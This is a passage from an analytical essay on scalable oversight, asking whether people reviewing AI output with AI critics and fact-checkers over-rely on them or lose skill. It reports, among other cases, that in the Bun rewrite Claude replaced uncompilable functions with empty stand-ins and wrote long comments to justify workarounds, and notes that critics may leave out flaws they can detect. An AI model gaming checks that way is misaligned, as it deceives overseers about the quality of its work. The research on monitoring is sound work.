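Most of the flaws on the assisted lists came from the model. Assisted labellers copied roughly as many comments from it as unaided labellers wrote, and edited only 15% of those they copied. Since their lists were about one and a half times as long, they must have written only about half as many comments of their own as unaided labellers did. Perhaps the model had already listed the flaws they would have found. Either way, the model did much of the flaw-finding that overseers supposedly need to practise. Assisted labellers took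 slightly longer because they had more to write, and did not use the model to save time.

Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The 45% figure covers both flaws the model listed and flaws it didn't, so it cannot show whether people became worse at noticing the flaws it left out. A critic may also leave out problems that it could in some sense detect. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could detect that a summary was poor without being able to identify what was wrong, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. An empty list of comments is therefore weaker evidence of good work than a reviewer might assume.

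Larger models got better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to point out. This suggests that critics can keep up with the systems they criticise, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. The outlook for the labeller's own part in the work is less encouraging, because the flaws also become harder for her to point out.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

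Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tried the same idea on code. To know where the bugs were, they paid contractors to plant some in ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors could test their bugs on a critic, and were asked to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the planted bugs unusually subtle. A second set of bugs were real mistakes by ChatGPT that an earlier reviewer had caught.

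Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| Who wrote the critique | How often it covered the serious problems | How often it contained invented bugs or nitpicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor alone | Least often | Least often |
| CriticGPT alone | Much more often | Most often |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as often as CriticGPT alone | In between |

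A contractor working with CriticGPT caught more bugs than a contractor working alone. The pair caught about as many as CriticGPT alone but raised fewer false alarms. So the contractors helped mainly by deleting bad comments, and they added few bugs that CriticGPT had missed. Judging someone else's comments is also the part of the work that a reviewer with a critic keeps practising.

These results do not show that reviewers can stop looking for bugs. The contractors reviewed short, unfamiliar pieces of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to the brevity of their reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They accept that some people could surely outperform the models. An engineer who has worked on the same program for years might catch much that a critic would miss, especially when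 a bug is spread over several files, a case this experiment did not cover.

CriticGPT caught more bugs when it made more claims, but it also invented more. To adjust this balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and scored each one on its predicted quality, plus a bonus for every passage it highlighted. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which were more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data. For the same coverage, a contractor working with CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did alone at any setting.

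The setting might also affect the reviewer. False alarms give her a reason to examine each comment, and a critic that is nearly always right could make her complacent. McAleese and colleagues did not study this.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another contractor preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help in slightly more than 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The benefit is easy to overstate, because a preferred critique can still be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make mistakes after reading about a bug that a model invented.

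McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a contractor re-rated the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem was real and lowered the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating fell substantially only 6% of the time. Part of that gap is due to selection, because the 24% includes only answers in which the critic had claimed to find a problem, and those were probably worse to begin with. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also have led a contractor to mark down a good answer. Still, first raters evidently miss some serious problems that a critic can help find.

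### From the laboratory to the pull request

OpenAI has since moved to a more capable critic than CriticGPT, which a later post on its Alignment Blog describes as built for simpler tasks and not suitable for practical use. The newer critic, a code reviewer, can look through a whole repository instead of a single snippet. Catching more bugs still means raising more false alarms, and developers can tell the reviewer to report only the most critical problems or as many as it can find. One newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex, caught more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms, so this trade-off may get easier as models improve.

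*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how OpenAI uses this reviewer. The talk reports that the reviewer examines every internal pull request and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. It also lists over-reliance by developers among the new risks. Another possible weakness is that the same Codex model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may miss the same bugs as the writer. A person who stops looking for bugs would then be relying on a review that is not very independent.

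Positive reactions, like the low share of findings that Anthropic's engineers mark as incorrect, suggest that programmers find the comments useful. Neither measures how many bugs the programmers would catch without the tool, or how closely they read the code when the tool finds nothing. To measure these, an experiment would have to compare reviews with and without the tool on bugs that the tool misses, as the breast-screening experiment did with cancers.

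### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues made such a comparison for fact-checking and varied what the assistant showed raters. The raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Three specially trained raters had already judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct.

The AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it fifty times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time.

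People could still contribute where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is consistent with a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. The review found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI.

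Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people judge those 280 sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table shows five of the ten groups. Its last two columns split the 280 sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for groups that did not see the verdict.

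| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of this plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate: two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

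One caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which matches the average of the accuracies for right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy overall. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, they were about 15 points more accurate than unaided raters on the sentences the assistant got right, but about 16 points less accurate on those it got wrong. The unaided raters came from the same pool and worked during the same period, so this is over-reliance in the strict sense. It occurred even though raters had read several warnings that the assistant could be misleading, and the display labelled its verdicts as possibly incorrect.

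When the AI was wrong about a sentence, raters who saw its confidence score still did significantly worse than unaided raters, whether they saw only a verdict and the score or everything. Raters who saw only a verdict also seemed less accurate on those sentences, but that difference could be due to chance. Reasons and confidence scores may make a verdict look better supported than it is.

The full display might do more good than harm on easier sentences, where the AI is rarely wrong, and Jain and colleagues saw some sign of this. Their result therefore applies most directly to overseers who handle cases that are hard for an AI, which are the cases many organisations will want people for.

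Evidence may have done no harm when the AI was wrong because it leaves the conclusion to the rater. The evidence may also have often been sound. The AI can select accurate quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. When that happens, raters who see only the quotations receive no wrong information. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified sentences by the final verdict and not by the quality of each step, so the experiment does not show what happens when the quotations themselves are misleading.

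Debate and plain search results neither helped nor hurt, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored them. This is plausible for debate, which gave people twice as much text as any other display and came from a model that hadn't been trained to argue both sides. It is less plausible for search results, because people who saw only those spent the longest on each sentence. They may have read the results carefully and learned little from them.

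Paying for accuracy made little difference. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. With the full display, they relied on the AI's wrong verdicts as much as raters without the bonus did. The bonus may have helped unaided raters with the sentences the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%, but that result was only just statistically significant. Among raters with a bonus, those who saw evidence had a smaller advantage (72.4% against 68.9%), which could have been due to chance. These results bear on the trials of learning with AI, where incentives looked like one possible reason for the mixed results, because they suggest that motivation alone does not protect people from a persuasive wrong verdict.

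### When the raters got better

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the evidence display to see what evidence could add to the division of labour between people and AI. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people judged the difficult sentences unaided. However, part of this gain may have come from practice, because the unaided ratings were from the first wave of the study and the later raters were probably more experienced.

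The third wave made a fairer comparison between four groups, which averaged 471 people each. One group had no help, one saw evidence, one saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts, and one saw all of these plus confidence scores. Unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% of the time on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

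Evidence no longer made a significant difference. When people judged the difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 90.5% if the people had evidence and 90.3% if they did not. The fullest display now lowered people's accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A practised rater may find the relevant web pages herself, so the assistant's search adds little. But its verdicts on these sentences were right only about 60% of the time, so as she improved, following them could reduce her accuracy more. An assistant that helps a reviewer in her first month could therefore hinder her in her sixth, even if neither the assistant nor the work has changed.

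The third wave shows no sign of deskilling, because unaided accuracy had gone up even though many people in the pool had used the assistant by then. Accuracy fell with the fullest display, but this was not a loss of skill either, because people from the same pool did better without that display in the same period.

But the third wave was not a test of deskilling. The reported averages combine raters who had used the assistant before with those who had not. In a hypothetical example, people who had always worked alone improved to 87%, and people who had used the assistant improved to only 79%. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 83%, about what the researchers found, but the assistant would have prevented half or more of the improvement its users could have made. The published averages cannot rule this out.

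There are other reasons for caution. Some raters had practised on similar tasks for other teams at Google DeepMind, and the least able may have stopped taking part. Sessions lasted between one and three hours, which is little time to lose a skill. Most raters were still learning to check facts, so any harm was more likely to be slower improvement than a decline in skill.

### When people already know the AI's answer

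Raters with the evidence display did not know what the assistant had concluded. But in many oversight jobs, the reviewer reads the AI's answer and reasons before checking them. Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects the reviewer's judgement (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026).

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing data from a well-known 2022 study, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. People said they had cross-examined the model, but on factual questions, those who had more than one exchange with it were less likely to answer correctly. The same was true in a replication. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

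The pattern does not prove that cross-examination is useless, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues accept that it does not explain why people also did well on reading comprehension. But if Recchia and colleagues are right about the factual questions, people could do better than the model on those only because they knew some facts that it lacked, and they had not shown that they could tell when it was wrong.

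For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer unaided. They gave 192 participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed an answer, discussed the question with a chatbot (GPT-3.5), and then answered again. The researchers selected the questions so that the model's direct answers were right for three of each participant's four questions.

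Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but a participant who accepted the model's direct answer every time would have scored 75%. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, 192 in all. They ended up with the right answer to 72 of these, or 38%, which is lower than the 50% expected from random guessing.

In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, or worked out the answer from the information it gave, or both. So some people can catch a model's mistakes in a subject they don't know. But this method depends on the model being inconsistent, and a more capable model, or one trying to deceive, might not contradict itself.

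Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's view and did better on the questions it got wrong, although the researchers had not planned to test that. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the analysis found no reliable advantage in how much they had improved. Their stated confidence also matched their accuracy less well. Like the debate in Jain's experiment, the arguments seem to have made people defer less to the model without clearly improving their judgement.

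### Looking for support

People had more time in the second experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers guessed, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and then did about twenty minutes of online research, with no other AI tools allowed. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. For half of the freelancers, GPT-4 also listed questions they could look up to check its answer.

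The list did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Among the first 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared among the remaining 39, after the researchers changed the instructions and began paying $15 for each correct answer. The list left nearly all of the thinking to the person, as supporters of the design argument recommend, but its questions may have been the problem, since experts judged that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

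A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they were also right 73% of the time, but their individual scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Most people who saw GPT-4's answers scored close to 75%, which is what they would have got by accepting every answer. Ten people are too few to establish that seeing the answers helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones, and the researchers recruited the ten separately instead of assigning them at random.

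The freelancers' confidence is better evidence of a problem. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of those who earned a bonus for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. An AI's explanation contains several claims, and a person who finds support for any of them may become more confident in the conclusion.

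One of their Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed by one word. GPT-4's explanation began by translating the opening phrase, which was the same in both. A careful participant could look up that phrase, find that GPT-4 had translated it correctly, and feel reassured without having learned anything about which option was right. A code reviewer could make a similar mistake by confirming three minor comments from a critic and then accepting the fourth, more important one without checking it.

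Automation complacency cannot explain this result, since complacent people check too little and the freelancers spent a long time checking. If Recchia and colleagues are right, an overseer can work hard and still fail because she starts from the machine's conclusion. The same could happen if she has only guessed the conclusion. For example, someone deciding whether a capable AI system is safe may expect it to pass before looking at any evidence.

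These experiments do not show that AI critics make people worse at oversight. Recchia and colleagues write that their results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly", because they tested only simple kinds of help. Except when it gave arguments for both sides or a list of questions, the AI defended its own answer, whereas a critic looks for faults. A critic might even counteract confirmation bias, as one seems to have done for the OpenAI labellers who became harsher when they saw its comments. But reviewers could then trust the critic too readily, and someone would have to notice its mistakes too.

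### No removal test

None of these studies gave overseers an AI critic for weeks and then took it away. Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues compared reviews with and without a critic, which shows how much a critic helps while reviewers are using it. Recchia's freelancers worked for weeks, but those who were given GPT-4's answers had them until the end. This group recorded a guess before seeing each answer, but also before doing any research, so the guesses would reflect their knowledge of law or Lojban more than their skill at checking.

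The closest studies have other limitations. Pedersen and colleagues followed doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of an AI polyp detector, but those doctors were examining patients, not judging the work of another AI. Rani and colleagues measured the unaided accuracy of people who checked claims with an AI over four weeks, but they had no comparison group that worked without AI.

The experiments support one step of the practice argument, that critics take over much of the work of finding flaws. Assisted labellers wrote fewer comments of their own, and contractors using CriticGPT kept or deleted its comments more often than they added new ones. But a short comparison of assisted and unassisted reviews cannot show whether people who work this way for a year become worse at finding flaws.

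Jain and colleagues may already have the data for a modest removal test. In their second wave, each rater belonged to only one of the ten groups, and some of those raters probably returned for the unaided part of the third wave. Comparing the returning raters by the help they had received earlier could show whether those who had seen the AI's verdicts improved less than those who had worked alone. The comparison would cover only a few hours of use, and it would be imperfect because people chose whether to return and some had used other versions of the assistant in between.

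## Which conditions of learning are missing in oversight

Nobody has tested the skill of overseers after taking away the AI critic they worked with, so claims about their skill have to rely on experiments with learners. How well those experiments apply to overseers depends on how a student with automated feedback differs from a reviewer with a critic. Research on oversight doesn't fill the gap, because it is itself removed from practice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, complain that most of it is conceptual argument or controlled studies of "mostly artificial verification tasks".

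Some differences between students and overseers make the students' results a poorer guide to oversight, without showing whether overseers will do better or worse. Others suggest that overseers will do worse, because the students had some protection that overseers lack.

### A skill or a verdict

A student works through fraction problems to get better at fractions, so if she is worse at them after using AI, the exercise has failed. For a code reviewer, unaided skill matters only because it helps her reach correct verdicts. A trial that finds weaker unaided skill in students has therefore measured the harm itself, but the same finding in overseers would show only a possible cause of wrong verdicts.

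People's aims also affect how they work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python complete programming tasks with an AI agent, then interviewed them. One said that AI might help finish the work but often did not help with learning. Participants generally wanted to stay involved when they were learning or doing research, and were happy to delegate when they only needed a working result. Reviewers mostly need a result, and a company with a long queue of pull requests has little reason to set aside time for practice as teachers do. Overseers may therefore lose more skill than learners who are at least trying to improve. This is a guess based on a few interviews, and nobody has tested it by giving people the same critic and varying only whether they were trying to learn.

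### When the help stops

Trials with learners usually end with a test taken without the AI, whereas reviewers normally keep their AI critic. A reviewer's unaided score is therefore weak evidence of how well they review on an ordinary day, when the critic is working.

A critic that misses a bug gives the reviewer no help with that bug. An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues put people in a similar position. Each participant did six tasks, and the researchers controlled the agent's first attempt at each. Two attempts were correct, two failed an automated check and came with a comment explaining the problem, and two contained a defect that the check missed. Participants readily spotted the faults that the check exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects it missed, although they had been told beforehand that it covered only basic functionality.

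In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than trust the check, such as running the code or questioning the agent, but they often did the wrong thing. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. In 23 cases, people did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but did not understand it.

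Thinking of the right test without a prompt is an unaided skill, even while an automated check is running. The learners' results are therefore still relevant to the bugs that a critic misses. The overseer's position is harder in one respect, because the learners knew they were working without help. The success rate of 28 out of 71 may not be typical, because it depends on which defects the researchers chose. People fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Everyone worked with the check, so the experiment cannot show that a passing check made people less careful.

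### Whose work it is

Students usually get automated feedback after making their own attempt. But a reviewer who opens an AI critic's list of bugs has often neither written the code nor looked for bugs herself, so she has no findings of her own to compare with the list.

An extreme case is the translation of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner supervised the job alone. The original had 535,496 lines. Over 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, and the finished change added just over a million lines. That is about 64 lines a minute, day and night, so nobody could have read it all as it was written. Instead, at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that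 wrote it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

Sumner mostly checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences between the old code and the new, but he also read a lot of the code himself, with the two versions side by side. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Once, after he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. It also began adding suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

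Learner trials don't measure the skill of noticing that a long comment is a bad sign, so they don't show whether such work would preserve that skill over 11 days or many years. In this case, Sumner's knowledge came from writing the first version of Bun himself, over a year, without AI. Someone who had only supervised translations would not have that experience. Mitchell and colleagues cite Dhanorkar and colleagues for the observation that developers who use agents become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggle to fix even simple problems.

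This is one engineer's account, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. He could also check the results easily, because the old program's test suite had more than a million checks and worked equally well on the new one. Most reviewers have no comparable test suite. I would not draw any conclusion about deskilling from this case.

### Feedback that is wrong

Most learners in these trials received feedback that was nearly always right. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), who are not the group that ran the Othello experiment, studied a rare exception in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* Their participants were taking an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois, where students read short pieces of Python and explained in plain English what the code did. An AI autograder marked each explanation right or wrong and then showed model answers, whatever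 the mark. In the course, it was about 87% accurate, roughly as good as the teaching assistants.

To produce more marking mistakes, the researchers set the program to mark two of four practice problems right and the other two wrong, no matter what the student had written. Students then answered slightly altered versions of the problems without feedback and earned 25 cents per correct answer. The analysis covered 29 students who did this in an interview, where they had to talk through their reactions to the feedback, and 36 who did it alone in an online survey. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often students got the altered problem right.

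| Practice answer | Mark | Later success, interview | Later success, survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right | Right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 61.7% | 36.3% |

Marking a wrong answer as right did harm in both settings. Students spent less time on the feedback when it began by telling them they were right, even though the model answers were on the same screen. Many who did read the model answers decided their own was "similar". Interviewees recognised their mistake an estimated 73% of the time when the autograder marked their answer wrong, but only 37% of the time when it marked their answer right. When students whose wrong answer had been marked right also got the altered problem wrong, they repeated the same mistake or made more mistakes in 60% of cases.

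Marking a right answer as wrong did clear harm only in the survey. Li and colleagues suspect that having to explain their thinking protected the interviewees. That is plausible, but students chose which version to take part in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also could not make anyone write a wrong answer, so they adjusted for the student, the question, the student's confidence and other factors, which is weaker than assigning mistakes at random. The later problems came in the same session, so the study did not measure lasting effects.

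For a code reviewer, the nearest equivalent to a wrong answer marked right is a bug that the critic doesn't report. The students missed their mistakes even with a model answer in front of them, and a reviewer has no model answer. But she didn't write the code, so she may be more willing to admit that it is wrong. On balance, I think the study suggests a worse outcome for overseers than trials with accurate feedback do. It is also a reason to worry more about the bugs a critic misses than about its false alarms.

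An AI critic can also fail on the same cases as the AI that did the work, which is a more awkward kind of error. Suppose an AI writes 100 changes, 10 of them flawed, and a company can choose between two critics that each judge 90 of the 100 correctly. Critic A's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, while critic B tends to make mistakes on the same changes as the writer.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
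| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed changes it flags, out of 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Sound changes it flags, out of 90 | 9 | 4 |
| Share of its warnings that are false | 9 of 18 | 4 of 8 |
| Flawed changes among those it does not flag | 1 of 82 | 6 of 92 |

A reviewer who carefully investigates every warning will find that half of them are false with either critic. She can't learn from this that B leaves six times as many flaws for her to find. A student with an unreliable autograder faces less of this problem, because there is no particular reason to expect a simple grading program to make the same mistakes as the student.

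Something like this may have happened with Bun. The AI reviewers caught serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, but Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced and his team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig always ran that step, but the Rust version dropped it from the released program, which broke a feature that had worked in testing. The writer and its reviewers were all copies of Claude, and none of them prevented this fault. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewer does not give the reviewer different knowledge. However, nineteen faults in a million lines is not many, and a human translator could easily have made the same mistake.

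Shared blind spots are also only partial. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 suggested questions for checking its answers. When an answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one of these questions would probably have helped a non-expert, but the suggestions did not help people in practice.

### Finding out the truth

Learners usually find out quickly how they did. In the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution on the same screen, yet the group with AI still did worse later. An overseer who approves a bad change may find out months later or never, and if she rejects a good one, probably nobody will tell her. This difference also suggests a worse outcome for overseers, since people can't correct a habit of missing problems if they don't know they missed any.

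The best evidence comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, started to suspect a trap and checked more thoroughly. Everyone saw their results, though, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

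Seeing the results hardly affected how confident people were. When they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Overseers who never learn whether they were right have to rely on their confidence, and a better display may increase it without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

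Organisations can provide feedback more easily than most of the other conditions of learning. Companies that pay people to label data often mix in items with known answers and tell the labellers how they did on them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied such a system and found that the choice of known items affects what people miss in the rest of their work.

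### Students and staff

Trials with novices mostly measure failure to acquire skill, so they are weak evidence about experienced reviewers. The colonoscopy studies did follow experienced people, but their results are inconclusive.

Experience seems to help people catch what a machine misses. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are imprecise. How much people had used AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowledge of programming helped rather than familiarity with the tool.

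Advanced programmers still missed more than four in ten, and skill may make people more likely to accept false reassurance. In the survey version of the autograder study, students who expected an A noticed only 18% of the wrong answers that the autograder had marked right, while the others noticed 28%. These wrong marks lowered the stronger students' later success rate from 45% to 19%, and the weaker students' from 24% to 11%. Li and colleagues think the stronger students were more sure of themselves. But both groups lost slightly more than half of their success rate, so the larger drop may only reflect the stronger students' higher starting rate. All the students were also beginners by professional standards.

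Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI especially in work slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new language. Agents make such work much easier to take on.

### Rare errors

Learners see plenty of mistakes, most of them their own. In the autograder study, 63% of the practice answers were wrong. Experiments on oversight also tend to include many errors, because researchers need something to measure. Dissanayake and colleagues made the agent's first attempt faulty in four of six tasks. But a reviewer working with a good agent and a good critic may go through dozens of changes without encountering a serious bug.

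People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of those cells on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

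Taking the majority verdict of seven students made misses slightly more frequent, because a majority vote lowers accuracy when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, if three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. A company that responds to missed bugs by adding two more reviewers and taking the majority verdict could therefore miss more bugs, if each reviewer would probably miss the bug alone.

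These students still knew what a cancerous cell looks like but had become less willing to say that they saw one. That matters for the inference from learners to overseers, because an overseer could miss half the bugs at work and still show no loss of skill on a removal test with equal numbers of good and bad examples. Rare errors are a strong reason to expect worse results from oversight, but they are a reason to expect deskilling only in so far as people who seldom see a bug get little practice at recognising one. A better critic makes this problem worse by leaving fewer errors among the changes it does not flag. In the invented example, the reviewer with critic A has to find one flawed change among the 82 it did not flag.

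Attention may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues kept the true proportion of cancerous cells at 20% and changed the proportion only among items with known answers. When half of those items showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of their work. So at least part of the effect depends on people's expectations, which an employer can influence.

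### Minutes or years, and what is at stake

Most of the chatbot trials gave people AI for less than an hour, whereas a reviewer may use a critic for years. The losses in these trials can't simply add up over that time, although Liu and colleagues raise the worry that a small loss after a quarter of an hour implies a large one after a year. In their better-controlled fraction experiment, the AI group later scored six points below the other group's 77%. If every session lowered scores by that much, someone who used AI once a day would be unable to solve any fractions within a fortnight. Some of the gap was probably a temporary reluctance to try. Lost practice could accumulate more slowly and last longer, and the twelve-week chess trial, in which students asked for more help as time went on, is some evidence that habits get worse. Over years, though, people also gain experience, change jobs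 and learn from colleagues. The short trials are therefore a poor guide to years of use, and I don't know whether they overstate or understate the long-term loss.

The stakes also differ. Liu's participants faced no penalty for a wrong answer, whereas a clinician may be sued and a reviewer can lose their job, so professionals would probably take more care. One participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and would have checked more if the tasks had been serious.

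Experiments that offered money had less encouraging results. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told half the participants about a £6 bonus they could earn if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the chatbot became at least ten points more accurate. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect on people's answers, and nobody earned it. Jain's raters were also offered bonuses and still followed the assistant's wrong verdicts. However, a bonus of a few pounds is a much smaller stake than a lawsuit, and none of these experiments threatened people with a loss.

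Real jobs also reward speed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Even so, a company that counts completed reviews discourages the people who take longer. Liability could also backfire if a reviewer who wrongly overrules the critic has more explaining to do than one who went along with it. I have seen no experiment on that.

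### Work the overseer cannot do alone

A student who keeps practising will eventually manage fractions without help. Her dependence on the AI is meant to be temporary, and the removal test shows whether it was. Some overseers will never be able to do the work without help. Sumner estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues did little better than guessing before they had any help.

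People who start so close to chance have almost no skill to lose, so the learner trials reveal little about them. Their oversight may still be poor, because they have no skill of their own to rely on when the machine is wrong. Li and colleagues interviewed one student who agreed with the autograder by default, even when it was wrong, because the student understood so little Python. A participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues understood what the program should produce but not all of the code, so accepted the code and ran the tests. Less experienced programmers in that study were worse at finding silent defects, but no less confident.

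People who can't do a whole job can still have skills relevant to it. Sumner could not have written a million lines of code in 11 days, but he could compare two versions of a function and tell when an excuse was too long. Overseers could lose abilities like these, which will probably matter more as AI takes on work that nobody could do alone. Learner trials rarely test these abilities because participants mostly solve whole problems.

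### The ten differences compared

| From learners to overseers | Does it weaken the inference? | Does it suggest a worse outcome for overseers? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim: gaining a skill → reaching a correct verdict | Yes, because lost skill is no longer the harm itself | Possibly, since nobody sets time aside for learning | Argument and a few interviews |
| Help: withdrawn → stays | Yes, while the critic works | Yes, for flaws the critic misses without any sign | One experiment with 36 people |
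| Work: own attempt → someone else's | Yes | Unclear | One engineer's account |
| Feedback: nearly always right → fallible, sometimes with shared blind spots | A little | Yes | One non-randomised study of 65 students; argument on shared blind spots |
| Truth: soon known → often never known | A little | Yes | Improvement between two rounds, without a comparison group |
| People: novices → trained staff | Yes, especially for failure to acquire skill | No, they probably do better, except on unfamiliar work | Small groups |
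| Errors: common → rare | Yes, because misses can rise without any loss of skill | Yes | Good for image sorting, untested for AI critics |
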